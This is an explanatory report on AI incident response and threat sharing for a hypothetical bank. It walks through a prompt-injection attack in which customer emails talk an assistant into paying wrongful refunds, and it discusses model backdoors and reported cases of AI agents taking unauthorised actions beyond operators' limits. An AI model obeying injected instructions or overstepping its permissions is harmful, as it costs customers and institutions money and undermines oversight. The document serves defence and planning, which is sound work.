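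Attackers who use AI agents, the subject of CISA's alert of November 30, 2026, leave even less time to respond. CISA recommends separate, tamper-protected logs, which preserve the evidence of a fast attack but don't stop it. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks may outpace human responders. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment while still letting staff act manually. The bank's payment system could suspend the assistant's refunds whenever they exceed a set number per hour. A false alarm would only delay some customers' refunds.

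### Restoring a version the bank can trust

After an attack by hostile email, engineers should check the assistant's standing instructions, document store, tool settings and any memory of earlier conversations rather than its model, which the email does not change. They can use a copy made before the attack to restore anything the attacker has altered. Nelson and colleagues advise checking such copies for tampering before using them.

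A backdoor in the model itself is harder to remove, because every saved copy may contain it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends rebuilding or retraining the model from a trusted starting point, but only the supplier can do that. The bank can return to a version from before the tampering, switch to another company's model or stop using a model. Any replacement needs the full set of tests.

Before restarting the assistant, the team should test it with the attack email that worked and with reworded versions of it. Lambros argues that recovery must also produce evidence for those who oversee the system. At the bank, this could be a short signed record of the cause, the repair, the test results and the person who approved the restart.

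### A timeline for the bank

Suppose a customer finds wording that gets the assistant to refund valid overdraft fees and posts that wording online. The payment system's checks can't prevent these refunds.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 9:40 p.m. | Nobody yet | The assistant pays the first wrong refund, of $35 |
| 10:30 p.m. | Duty manager and on-call engineer | They receive an automatic alert that refunds are far above the normal hourly rate |
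| 10:36 p.m. | Duty manager and engineer | The manager orders a stop. The engineer disables the assistant's payment account, revokes its current credentials and holds unfinished refunds. The engineer also revokes its permission to send email, and incoming mail goes to employees |
| 10:50 p.m. | Engineer | Preserves the emails, prompts, outputs, documents, tool calls and payment log, along with the model version and settings. Asks the supplier to keep its records |
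| 11:30 p.m. | Head of security, as incident lead | Declares an incident, finds 26 wrong refunds worth $910, checks whether the assistant disclosed any customer's details and informs the head of customer service |
| Sunday morning | Lawyer and fraud team | The lawyer decides which regulators, customers or police the bank must tell. The fraud team decides which refunds to reverse |
| Monday | Engineers | Add a rule to the payment system on which overdraft fees qualify, then rerun the tests |
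| Tuesday | Head of customer service | Lets the assistant answer general questions again, while employees issue all refunds |
| Two weeks later | Incident lead | Reports the cause, cost and repairs to the board committee, and shares the wording with FS-ISAC |

The manager stops the refunds before anyone declares an incident, because more money would go out during an investigation. At the same rate, refunds would have reached the $2,000 daily cap before midnight and could have started again when the cap reset.

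The engineer revokes the assistant's email permission even though nobody has seen a leak. If the assistant follows strangers' instructions about refunds, it may also follow their instructions to disclose customers' details. Nelson and colleagues describe an alternative, diverting attackers to a closed environment to watch them, but advise consulting lawyers first. This would delay containment, and the bank has little reason to take that risk because its logs already contain the attackers' emails.

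NIST gives no deadlines for notifying regulators or customers, because these depend on the laws that apply to each organisation. The bank's lawyers should put the deadlines that apply to it in the plan, with the telephone numbers to call, so that nobody has to look them up during an incident.

### Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. CISA held the federal government's first such exercise on AI security with private companies in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 specialists took part, from government agencies and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A second exercise, in September 2024 at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, simulated an incident in the financial sector. The main lesson was that companies and agencies needed an agreed way to exchange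 information during an AI incident. CISA used both exercises to develop its collaboration playbook.

The bank can run a smaller exercise with its own timeline. Saul recommends including engineers and business owners, and having analysts retrieve the evidence for a simulated case. An engineer should also revoke a real credential on the test system, because discussing the procedure won't show whether it takes two hours or breaks something else.

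In May 2026 a reporter alerted CISA that keys to some of its cloud systems were in a public code repository. CISA had no playbook for such a case and had to write one during the response, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Replacing the keys also took longer than expected because CISA's systems were complex and connected to those of its partners.

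### The practices for incidents in training and testing

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They cover control incidents, in which an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to, and near-misses that could foreseeably have become control incidents. Organisations should report to CISA where the law requires it, and can voluntarily send details to CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, as The Vanguard USA reports.

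An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises this scope in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The executive says four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them. The practices also exclude actions caused by prompt injection, the bank's main worry.

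Both criticisms are accurate, but both groups have some guidance. Under SP 800-61, an organisation can treat a break-in by someone else's agent as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and a bank can do the same if its assistant obeys a hostile email. Outside victims lack advice on how to get evidence from the company that ran the agent, and they may hear about the incident late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A bank that deletes its logs after 90 days could learn of such a breach too late to investigate it, so six months would be a safer minimum.

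## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities

Under the bank's incident plan, the incident lead tells FS-ISAC about the refund wording two weeks after the attack. This is late because the wording is already online, and any other bank with a similar assistant could lose money the next day. A short warning on Sunday morning would help those banks more than a full report later. Before sending the warning, the bank has to decide what to share, with whom, in what form and under what legal protection.

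The best recipient is usually whoever can act on the information.

| What the bank has found | Who can act on it | Where to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Email wording that wins refunds from an assistant | Other banks with similar assistants | FS-ISAC |
| A phrase that makes the supplier's model ignore its instructions | The supplier | The supplier's security contact |
| A flaw in a software library that the document store uses | The library's developers | The developers, or VINCE, the platform CISA uses for such reports |
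| Repeated thefts by an organised group | Investigators | The police or FBI, and CISA |
| Wrong refunds with no attacker | Other organisations that run agents | MITRE's AI incident-sharing service |

Reporting a flaw takes more care than reporting an attack that is already public, because the report could help criminals until a fix exists. Researchers therefore normally use "coordinated disclosure". They tell the developers privately, the developers prepare a fix, and both publish on an agreed date.

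### One report, from the bank to CISA and back

The bank's warning might travel like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | Sends FS-ISAC the wording and a stopgap, which is to have employees approve overdraft refunds | TLP:GREEN |
| 2 | Bank | Tells two named FS-ISAC analysts how much it lost and which rule its payment system lacks | TLP:RED |
| 3 | FS-ISAC | Checks the warning, removes the bank's name and sends it to members | TLP:GREEN |
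| 4 | Another member | Finds the wording in its own mail and reports that a reworded version also works | TLP:AMBER |
| 5 | FS-ISAC | Sends CISA a combined report, with both banks' consent | TLP:AMBER |
| 6 | CISA | Compares it with reports from other sectors and publishes advice | TLP:CLEAR |
| 7 | FS-ISAC | Forwards the advice with a note on what it means for banks | TLP:CLEAR |

The markings come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which sets how widely recipients may share information. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, RED is for named recipients only, AMBER for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, GREEN for a trusted community and CLEAR for anyone. AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. The bank splits its report in two because the wording is already public, but the gap in the payment system is not, and a thief could use it until Monday's repair.

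TLP has no legal force and works only if people respect it. In October 2026, news of a serious flaw in the programming language PHP leaked a day before the planned announcement. According to a complaint by the security company Akamai, reported by Hackaday, a researcher then published a reconstruction of the flaw before a fix existed, and attacks began before most administrators knew about the flaw. Whatever a report's marking, the bank should therefore leave out details that recipients don't need and that would do serious damage if they leaked.

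Step 7 already happens in other sectors. Two days after the White House announced a federal clearinghouse for software flaws in July 2026, WaterISAC, the water industry's ISAC, sent its members a summary marked TLP:CLEAR. *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) includes an analyst's note saying that WaterISAC takes part in the scheme, will pass on anything that concerns water systems, and can tell members how to apply to join directly. A small utility with no one to follow federal announcements therefore gets the relevant part in a paragraph.

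### Formats that machines can read

A large bank may receive thousands of indicators, such as hostile web addresses, in a day, which is too many to handle by email. Two standards let computers exchange them. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending those descriptions between systems. MITRE developed both for DHS. OASIS, an international standards body, now maintains them.

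A STIX description is a set of linked records. For the refund attack, one record could hold the pattern to look for, such as a sender's address, and the date after which that pattern is probably out of date. Another could identify the technique by its ATLAS identifier, and a third could give the recommended response. Each record can have its own TLP marking. A member's mail filter can load the pattern within minutes, without anyone retyping it.

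This works better for addresses than for prompt injection, because an attacker can reword a blocked email, and a looser pattern would also block honest customers. The bank should therefore also explain plainly why the wording works, for example that the assistant accepts a customer's claim that the bank has already admitted a mistake. Engineers at other banks can then test their own systems for that weakness, whatever wording an attacker uses.

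### CISA's playbook for AI

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after its two tabletop exercises. It is mainly for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that works with companies on shared threats. The playbook describes how partners can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which legal protections apply and what CISA does with a report (CISA, 2025).

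The playbook covers more than completed attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* lists malicious activity against AI systems, suspicious behaviour and threat assessments among the information CISA wants. A checklist helps the sender cover the basic facts, including what happened, how someone discovered it, which AI system it affected and how the organisation has responded. The bank can fill in most of this from its logs and its inventory entry. It should do so as an exercise before an incident, to find out what it isn't recording.

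The sender can use an encrypted form on CISA's website, and JCDC partners should also email their contact there. CISA first assesses how urgent the report is, then analyses it and adds information from other sources. Where needed, it discusses the report with other partners, and it may publish the result. The extra information is the main reason to involve CISA. FS-ISAC can tell the bank whether other financial firms have seen the attack, but it may not know that the same attack worked on a hospital's appointment assistant last week.

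The playbook is voluntary. A regional bank is unlikely to be a JCDC partner, but it can still use the web form or let FS-ISAC report for it. The playbook was written before agents like the bank's assistant were common, so the bank should add the agent's tools and permissions to its answers. Otherwise, someone who reads that a chatbot "followed hostile instructions" can't judge how serious the incident was, because they don't know whether the chatbot could move money.

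### MITRE's incident sharing and the planned AI-ISAC

MITRE started its AI Incident Sharing service in October 2024 with companies from the Secure AI project. An organisation describes an incident on a web form, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the data with a group of trusted members. MITRE considers organisations for membership if they submit incidents, so submitting one improves their chance of seeing other organisations' incidents.

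The service covers accidents as well as attacks, so it could accept a report of the 40 wrong refunds that the assistant might pay after misreading a fee schedule. FS-ISAC's members would have little use for an urgent warning about one bank's badly worded schedule. But a hundred such reports from different industries could show that agents often misread tables, or that a certain kind of approval step rarely catches mistakes. They could also begin to supply the frequency figures that ATLAS lacks. MITRE would still know only about the incidents that organisations noticed and chose to report, so its counts would be a poor estimate of how often attacks happen.

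The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center dedicated to AI threats, the AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), led by DHS. In February 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that government and industry were still discussing it. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and knew of no launch date. He said the government did not want to duplicate something private companies might already have.

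The argument for an AI-ISAC is that products in every sector now use the same few models. An attack that works on a bank's assistant may also work on an airline's, but existing ISACs each serve one industry. But an AI-ISAC would be one more organisation to join, with its own forms and meetings, and most members would gain the same benefit if the existing ISACs promptly passed AI reports to one another. The bank has no reason to wait for a new body, since FS-ISAC can already take its report.

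### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. According to MeriTalk, Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, told a conference in October 2026 that his team had used an advanced model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands remotely. Many of the affected programs are open source, and volunteer maintainers say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them.

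President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury Secretary to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with CISA, NSA and the National Cyber Director. Participation is voluntary. The administration announced the result, Gold Eagle, on July 14. It handles a flaw in five stages:

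1. **Intake.** Anyone can report a flaw. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* notes that people can do so anonymously, or leave contact details if they want to join the discussions with the software's maker.
2. **Validation.** The system checks whether the flaw is real, since AI tools also produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.
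3. **Removal of duplicates.** When 50 researchers point similar models at the same library, many will find the same flaw, and its developers need to hear about it only once.
4. **Disclosure.** A report that meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.
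5. **Prioritised fixes.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws matter most and help to produce and distribute the patches.

Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate the search itself, so that participants don't all scan the same programs while nobody looks at others.

Early descriptions of the scheme differ on where a vulnerability report enters. Launch coverage, including an article by Cybersecurity Dive, describes VINCE as the entry point. But according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA said in August that Gold Eagle does the first sorting and VINCE remains its main tool for working on the cases that pass. Under CISA's guidance, quoted by Mondaq, people with a "traditional" report should keep using VINCE. A bank engineer who finds one flaw by hand should therefore report it to the developers or through VINCE, while Gold Eagle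 was built for reporters such as a company whose AI tools have found 3,000 flaws.

The bank will probably gain more from the patches than from the reporting. To match a patch with the components in its SBOMs, it needs a common name for each flaw, which usually comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list that MITRE maintains with federal money. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that speakers at a security conference in March 2026 called the list "weirdly fragile" because of funding disputes, old infrastructure and the growing number of AI-related threats. If the CVE numbering system were lost, a clearinghouse couldn't make up for it, because its recipients' tools depend on those numbers.

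Gold Eagle is less suited to the hostile email. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the law that lets CISA receive such reports defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A model's tendency to follow instructions from strangers arguably fits that definition. But Gold Eagle's process is meant to end in a patch, and nobody can patch a model so that it never again follows instructions in a persuasive email.

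### Can Gold Eagle cope?

In an August 2026 article, Cybersecurity Dive reported the doubts of several security specialists, the most serious of which was about staffing. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, said that the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon group that handles VINCE cases, cannot afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.

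CISA's forecast adds to this worry. Gazlay said in October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI doing the initial sorting. Suppose 200,000 reports arrive in a year and the software correctly discards 95% as duplicates, mistakes or trivial flaws. If each of the remaining 10,000 takes an analyst one working day, the centre needs about 45 full-time analysts. If the software discards only 80%, the centre needs about 180. Gold Eagle's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well the software sorts reports, and the government has not said what share it can correctly discard.

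Gazlay said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he wants proof of a flaw's effect before he tells anyone to act. He would put flaws in internet-facing systems first, along with those that attackers are known to exploit. This is sensible for an agency that cannot fix everything, but it carries a risk for AI agents, because outsiders can reach an internal system through an assistant that reads strangers' email and can connect to that system. The bank should treat its document store as exposed to outsiders even though nobody can open it from the internet.

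Other objections concern the clearinghouse's reach. Moussouris pointed out that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent", and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard expects most people to report to developers first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needs national coordination. Lorenc also thinks the concern about validation is a little out of date, because organisations have become much better at separating real findings from false ones.

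A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. An intruder who got into VINCE could learn of weaknesses in many products at once, without breaking into each company separately. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials said at the launch that they were building a way to distribute the findings without leaks. The clearinghouse need not keep full technical details of every flaw in one place for long, and deleting them after a fix would leave less for an intruder to steal.

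The Treasury, which was chosen to lead, had relevant contacts because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, the Anthropic model known for finding flaws. Moussouris argues, however, that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers have built over decades with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA but not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security company Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and rebuild its partnerships than create anything new.

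Some of these critics have a commercial interest in the answer. Chainguard runs Athena, an industry programme with similar aims, and Luta Security sells advice on handling vulnerability reports. The Linux Foundation, IBM and Red Hat have started programmes too. But the critics' arguments about staffing and trust don't depend on who makes them, and Lorenc and Moussouris also think Gold Eagle could usefully tell operators which patches matter and what to do when they can't install one. The government knows more than any company about what foreign spies are looking for, which would help developers decide what to fix first. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, who expects small operators that can't find flaws themselves to benefit most.

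Moussouris recommends measuring a baseline now, because without one nobody will know whether the scheme helped. The number of reports received would be a poor measure, because AI will increase it whether or not the scheme works. The time between a report and the day most users have installed the fix would be better. One figure to improve on comes from the security company Mandiant, which reported in March 2026 that patches came out on average seven days after attackers had begun to exploit a flaw.

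### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (usually called CISA 2015, though the abbreviation doesn't refer to the agency) reduces the legal risks a company takes when it tells its rivals and the government about an attack. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which counter one. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) and Mondaq describe its main protections.

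| Protection | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|
| Liability | Nobody can successfully sue the bank for sharing threat information, monitoring its network or using defensive measures, if it follows the Act's rules |
| Antitrust | Exchanging threat information with rival banks does not count as collusion |
| Confidentiality | Agencies have to keep the bank's commercial information confidential |
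| Legal privilege | The bank can share facts about an attack without losing the right to keep its lawyers' advice secret |
| Regulation | Regulators can't use what the bank shared to take action against its lawful activities |

To qualify for these protections, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The bank would delete the names and account numbers in the emails but keep the hostile wording. The Act also doesn't excuse the harm that an incident causes, so if the assistant sent one customer's details to another, the customer whose details leaked can still sue.

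Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* explains that the Act covers information about AI only if it qualifies as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The refund wording should qualify, because it describes a way to get past a safeguard. A report that the assistant misread a fee schedule is harder to fit into either category, because there was no attack. The bank's lawyers should review such a report before the bank shares it with anyone outside.

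### When the Act expires

The Act is in force in early December 2026 and runs through December 11. Articles from the summer of 2026 give September 30 as its expiry date because they predate another extension, which Congress passed at the end of September. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (November 2026) give the new date.

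Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term. It expired during the government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, and returned on November 12 with a new end date of January 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before the president signed a further extension on February 3, which applied retroactively to cover the earlier gaps.

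A longer renewal has wide support. Section 1706 of the House-passed annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. On November 1, thirty-five business associations wrote to ask Congress to keep it. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, as the main obstacle because he wants the renewal to address free speech concerns.

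On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. He said the text could appear over the weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators were discussing funding into late March (The Ritz Herald, 2026, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*). The Act could therefore be extended by ten years, by about three months or not at all, and the bank should check which applies before it shares anything after December 11.

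Sources disagree about how much a lapse in the law matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the 2025 lapse had little effect on sharing, but Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that officials and executives feared the government was receiving less information. Neither gives figures. The lapse also lasted only six weeks, and companies expected Congress to renew the law, so they may have carried on as before. A permanent expiry could change their behaviour more.

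Supporters of the Act credit it with successes that are just as hard to measure. Brown writes that it enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks, which included sharing information with 80 other countries. Telephone companies under attack by a foreign government might well have called the FBI without the Act, but getting legal approval would probably have taken longer.

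Losing the Act would hurt Gold Eagle more than an established ISAC, because Gold Eagle is still persuading companies to take part. A senior White House official said at its launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. If the Act lapses, Mondaq suggests looking for protection in the terms of each sharing scheme. A contract can bind the members of FS-ISAC to confidentiality, but it can't stop an outsider from suing or change antitrust law. Under the Act, what the bank shared before the expiry date would stay protected.

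### ANCHOR-CI and the lost protections

As well as threat indicators, information sharing includes meetings where executives and officials discuss which dangers are growing and how a whole sector should respond. For years they met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS abolished in March 2025. In 2026 DHS set up a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

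The new DHS body for sharing threats to critical infrastructure restores a formal place to talk, but its founding document omits the liability protections that came with the old one, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, says industry leaders relied on those protections to discuss vulnerabilities frankly without antitrust or regulatory trouble.

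The 2015 Act fills only part of this gap. Suppose security chiefs from ten banks meet under ANCHOR-CI. If one of them describes the refund wording, the Act should apply, as it would in an email to FS-ISAC. If they discuss whether a certain AI supplier is too careless for any of them to use, they are no longer exchanging indicators, and the supplier's lawyers might call the discussion a boycott. People would probably attend but say little, so DHS would learn less from these meetings than it did under CIPAC.

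### Why companies keep quiet

Companies most often give legal risk as their reason for not sharing, and unclear rules add to that risk. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there is little detail on how Gold Eagle protects those who report voluntarily. A company may be especially reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet. Barney cites SolarWinds, the software company that Russian spies used to reach its customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what they had told investors, and did not drop the case until 2025. Security chiefs who remember the lawsuit may prefer to put as little in writing as possible.

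Liability laws can't prevent damage to a bank's reputation. If customers hear that strangers can talk the bank's assistant into paying refunds, some will wonder what else it gives away. Anonymous reports help, but other firms in a small sector may guess the source from details such as the date or the type of fee. FS-ISAC could wait until it has two similar reports and combine them, but this would delay the warning.

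Members can also receive warnings without sending any. Suppose it costs the bank $2,000 in staff and lawyers' time to write up the refund attack, and the warning saves each of 50 other banks an average of $500. The other banks save $25,000 in total, but the bank that reported the attack gains only the hope that others will do the same next time. If every bank reasons this way, none will report, and dues don't solve the problem because members who never report pay them too. One remedy is MITRE's practice of considering contributors for membership. Another is to make reporting cheaper, with a form that an analyst can fill in within 20 minutes and wording that the lawyers have approved in advance. A third is a duty to report, which CISA's coming rule on serious incidents will impose on many companies.

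Sharing also depends on funding for the staff who receive and check the reports. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves states, cities, counties, schools and other public bodies. For about two decades federal money let it offer most of its services free, and it had more than 18,000 members. CISA cut about $10 million of that support in March 2025 and ended its funding agreement on September 30, 2025, the day before the 2015 Act first lapsed. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, replaced free membership with paid membership.

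A fee does not have to ruin an ISAC, since banks have always paid for FS-ISAC. But a bank can weigh its dues against the theft that membership prevents, while a county has to pay them from the same budget as roads and schools. The places most likely to leave are those without their own security staff, which need the warnings most. The remaining members also lose information, because attackers often try new methods on poorly defended towns first, and towns that have left no longer share what they see.

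## How sector groups adapt the guidance

ISACs and other industry bodies also rewrite general guidance for their members. NIST wrote the AI RMF for every sector, so it doesn't cover specifics such as refunds, infusion pumps or county tax records. It states each outcome in one sentence, and each organisation has to work out what that means for its own systems. If a sector group does that work once, thousands of firms can start from the result.

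### What a sector version changes

Sector groups choose the parts of the general guidance that matter most to their members, then add the laws that bind those members and the kinds of system most of them run. They turn broad outcomes into questions or control objectives. A control objective describes what a safeguard has to achieve, in more detail than a framework's outcome but without naming a product or setting. They also have to scale the list so that a credit union with 40 employees doesn't face the same work as a global bank.

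Shutting down a misbehaving AI system is a good example. At the bank, an engineer disables the assistant's payment account and some customers wait for their refunds. A hospital might use a model to monitor patients' vital signs for early sepsis, and stopping it abruptly could leave a dangerously ill patient unnoticed. The hospital's version of the objective therefore also needs to cover who checks the patients until the system returns. A small town may have nobody on duty at night, so its version might have to let the supplier stop the system.

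### The six resources for finance

Finance has gone furthest in adapting the guidance. Its work grew out of the U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), which drew on 42 interviews with financial firms, technology companies and others. Treasury suggested at the time that the AI RMF could be expanded and tailored for finance.

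On February 18, 2026, the Treasury said it would release six AI resources that month, as Mcarthur (2026) reported in *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative*. Two came out the next day. The other four followed in March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026).

| Resource | Content | Possible use for the bank's assistant |
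|---|---|---|
| AI Lexicon | Definitions of common AI terms | A starting point for contracts and incident reports |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) | 230 control objectives, with guidance | A check on the bank's whole AI programme |
| Identity and authentication papers | Ten tactics that criminals use against identity checks, with countermeasures; advice for policymakers | Verifying customers who ask for refunds above $200 |
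| Explainability paper | Steps for making generative AI more transparent | Deciding what to record about each refund |
| Data Nutrition Labeling | A structured way to evaluate data quality | Labelling each fee schedule with its source, owner and date |
| AI-enhanced fraud paper | Current AI fraud, staff training and responses to deepfakes | Training the employees who approve refunds |

The identity and fraud papers are mainly about criminals who use AI, so they do little to secure the assistant itself. CFOtech reports that more than 130 experts spent 18 months on the identity papers, which propose 20 actions for government and regulators.

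The Lexicon could help the bank and its supplier agree on what "prompt injection" means. But ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) notes that the Lexicon is optional, does not represent official Treasury views and does not govern the interpretation of private contracts. To bind its supplier to a definition, the bank has to check that the definition suits the deal and write it into the contract.

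All six resources came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) and the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the industry council has more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and FS-ISAC, and the government committee consists of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies.

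### The financial version of the AI RMF

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, co-wrote the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) and hosts it on its website. More than 100 financial institutions and NIST contributed. The framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), although people often call it the Treasury's framework and FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) likens it to a new "regulatory sheriff".

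The institute kept NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and added its own control objectives underneath. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Most subcategories have between three and five. The framework has four parts:

- a questionnaire, which places a firm in one of four stages of AI adoption;
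- a risk and control matrix, which lists the objectives, the risk that each one addresses and the stages to which it applies;
- a guidebook, which explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix;
- a reference guide, with sample controls and evidence for every objective.

The stage determines how many objectives apply. Each stage includes those of the stages before it.

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Objectives | Added at this stage |
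|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Little AI, and none in critical functions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Low-risk, non-critical tasks | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Higher-risk applications that drive some outcomes | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI throughout the firm, including autonomous decisions | 230 | 37 |

The questionnaire covers business impact, governance, how the firm deploys AI, its use of outside suppliers, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. According to FTI Consulting, a firm reads the statements for the Embedded stage first and works down, stopping at the first stage where any statement applies.

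This rule could put the bank in the top stage, Embedded, because of one assistant. That stage includes AI that makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, and the assistant reads account details and pays refunds without human approval. A more lenient reader could choose Evolving, arguing that a $200 refund is not a critical business decision. Minimal is harder to defend, because KPMG says AI at that stage does not face customers or handle sensitive data.

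The bank has a reason to choose Minimal over Evolving, because it would have 67 fewer objectives to meet. FTI Consulting advises firms in doubt to choose the higher stage, because a firm that underestimates its use of AI may never see the controls it needs. Choosing the higher stage also means more work for consultants, but the advice is sound for a bank whose assistant can move money.

FTI Consulting also noticed that a firm needs to know where it uses AI before it can answer the questionnaire, but building that inventory is itself one of the tasks in the matrix. The six inventory objectives, numbered under GV-1.6, range from finding undeclared tools to analysing the risk of all AI systems together. The bank has already listed its systems, so it can go straight to the questionnaire. A firm without a list should make a rough one first and correct it later.

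### From a NIST sentence to the assistant

The table uses Govern 1.1, the subcategory on legal requirements, to show how much detail each step adds. NIST wrote the first entry, and the Cyber Risk Institute wrote the objective summarised in the second. The last two are invented examples of what the bank might write.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| NIST subcategory, Govern 1.1 | The organisation understands, manages and documents legal and regulatory requirements involving AI |
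| Financial control objective, GV-1.1.1 | The organisation identifies and monitors the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply, and builds them into its AI policies and operations. It updates its documents and keeps verifying compliance as requirements change |
| The bank's control | The compliance officer keeps a list of the legal and contractual duties that affect the assistant. Beside each duty is the setting or procedure that fulfils it. No new tool goes live until the officer has updated the list |
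| The bank's evidence | The dated list; the approval record for the newest tool; a test in which the email tool refuses to send account details to an address that is not on file |

The institute's objective adds contracts and continuing checks, which are easy to forget. It doesn't mention email, refunds or agents, so the bank still has to work out for itself how the objective applies to them, which is the last and hardest step. The reference guide is more help here because it gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence in all.

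Much of the bank's earlier work also counts towards the framework. FTI Consulting lists objectives that would apply to a customer service chatbot and to employees' use of ChatGPT, and the bank has already done work that matches several of them.

| Objective | Subject | What the bank already has |
|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2.1 | How people supervise AI | Employee approval for refunds above $200 |
| GV-6.1.1 | Choosing outside suppliers | The questions it asked the model's supplier |
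| GV-6.2.3 | Service agreements with suppliers | Contract terms on usage limits and notice of changes |
| MS-2.4.1 | Monitoring performance in use | The alert when refunds rise suddenly |
| MG-4.1.6 | Incident response | The plan and timeline for a wrongful refund |

### What counts as evidence

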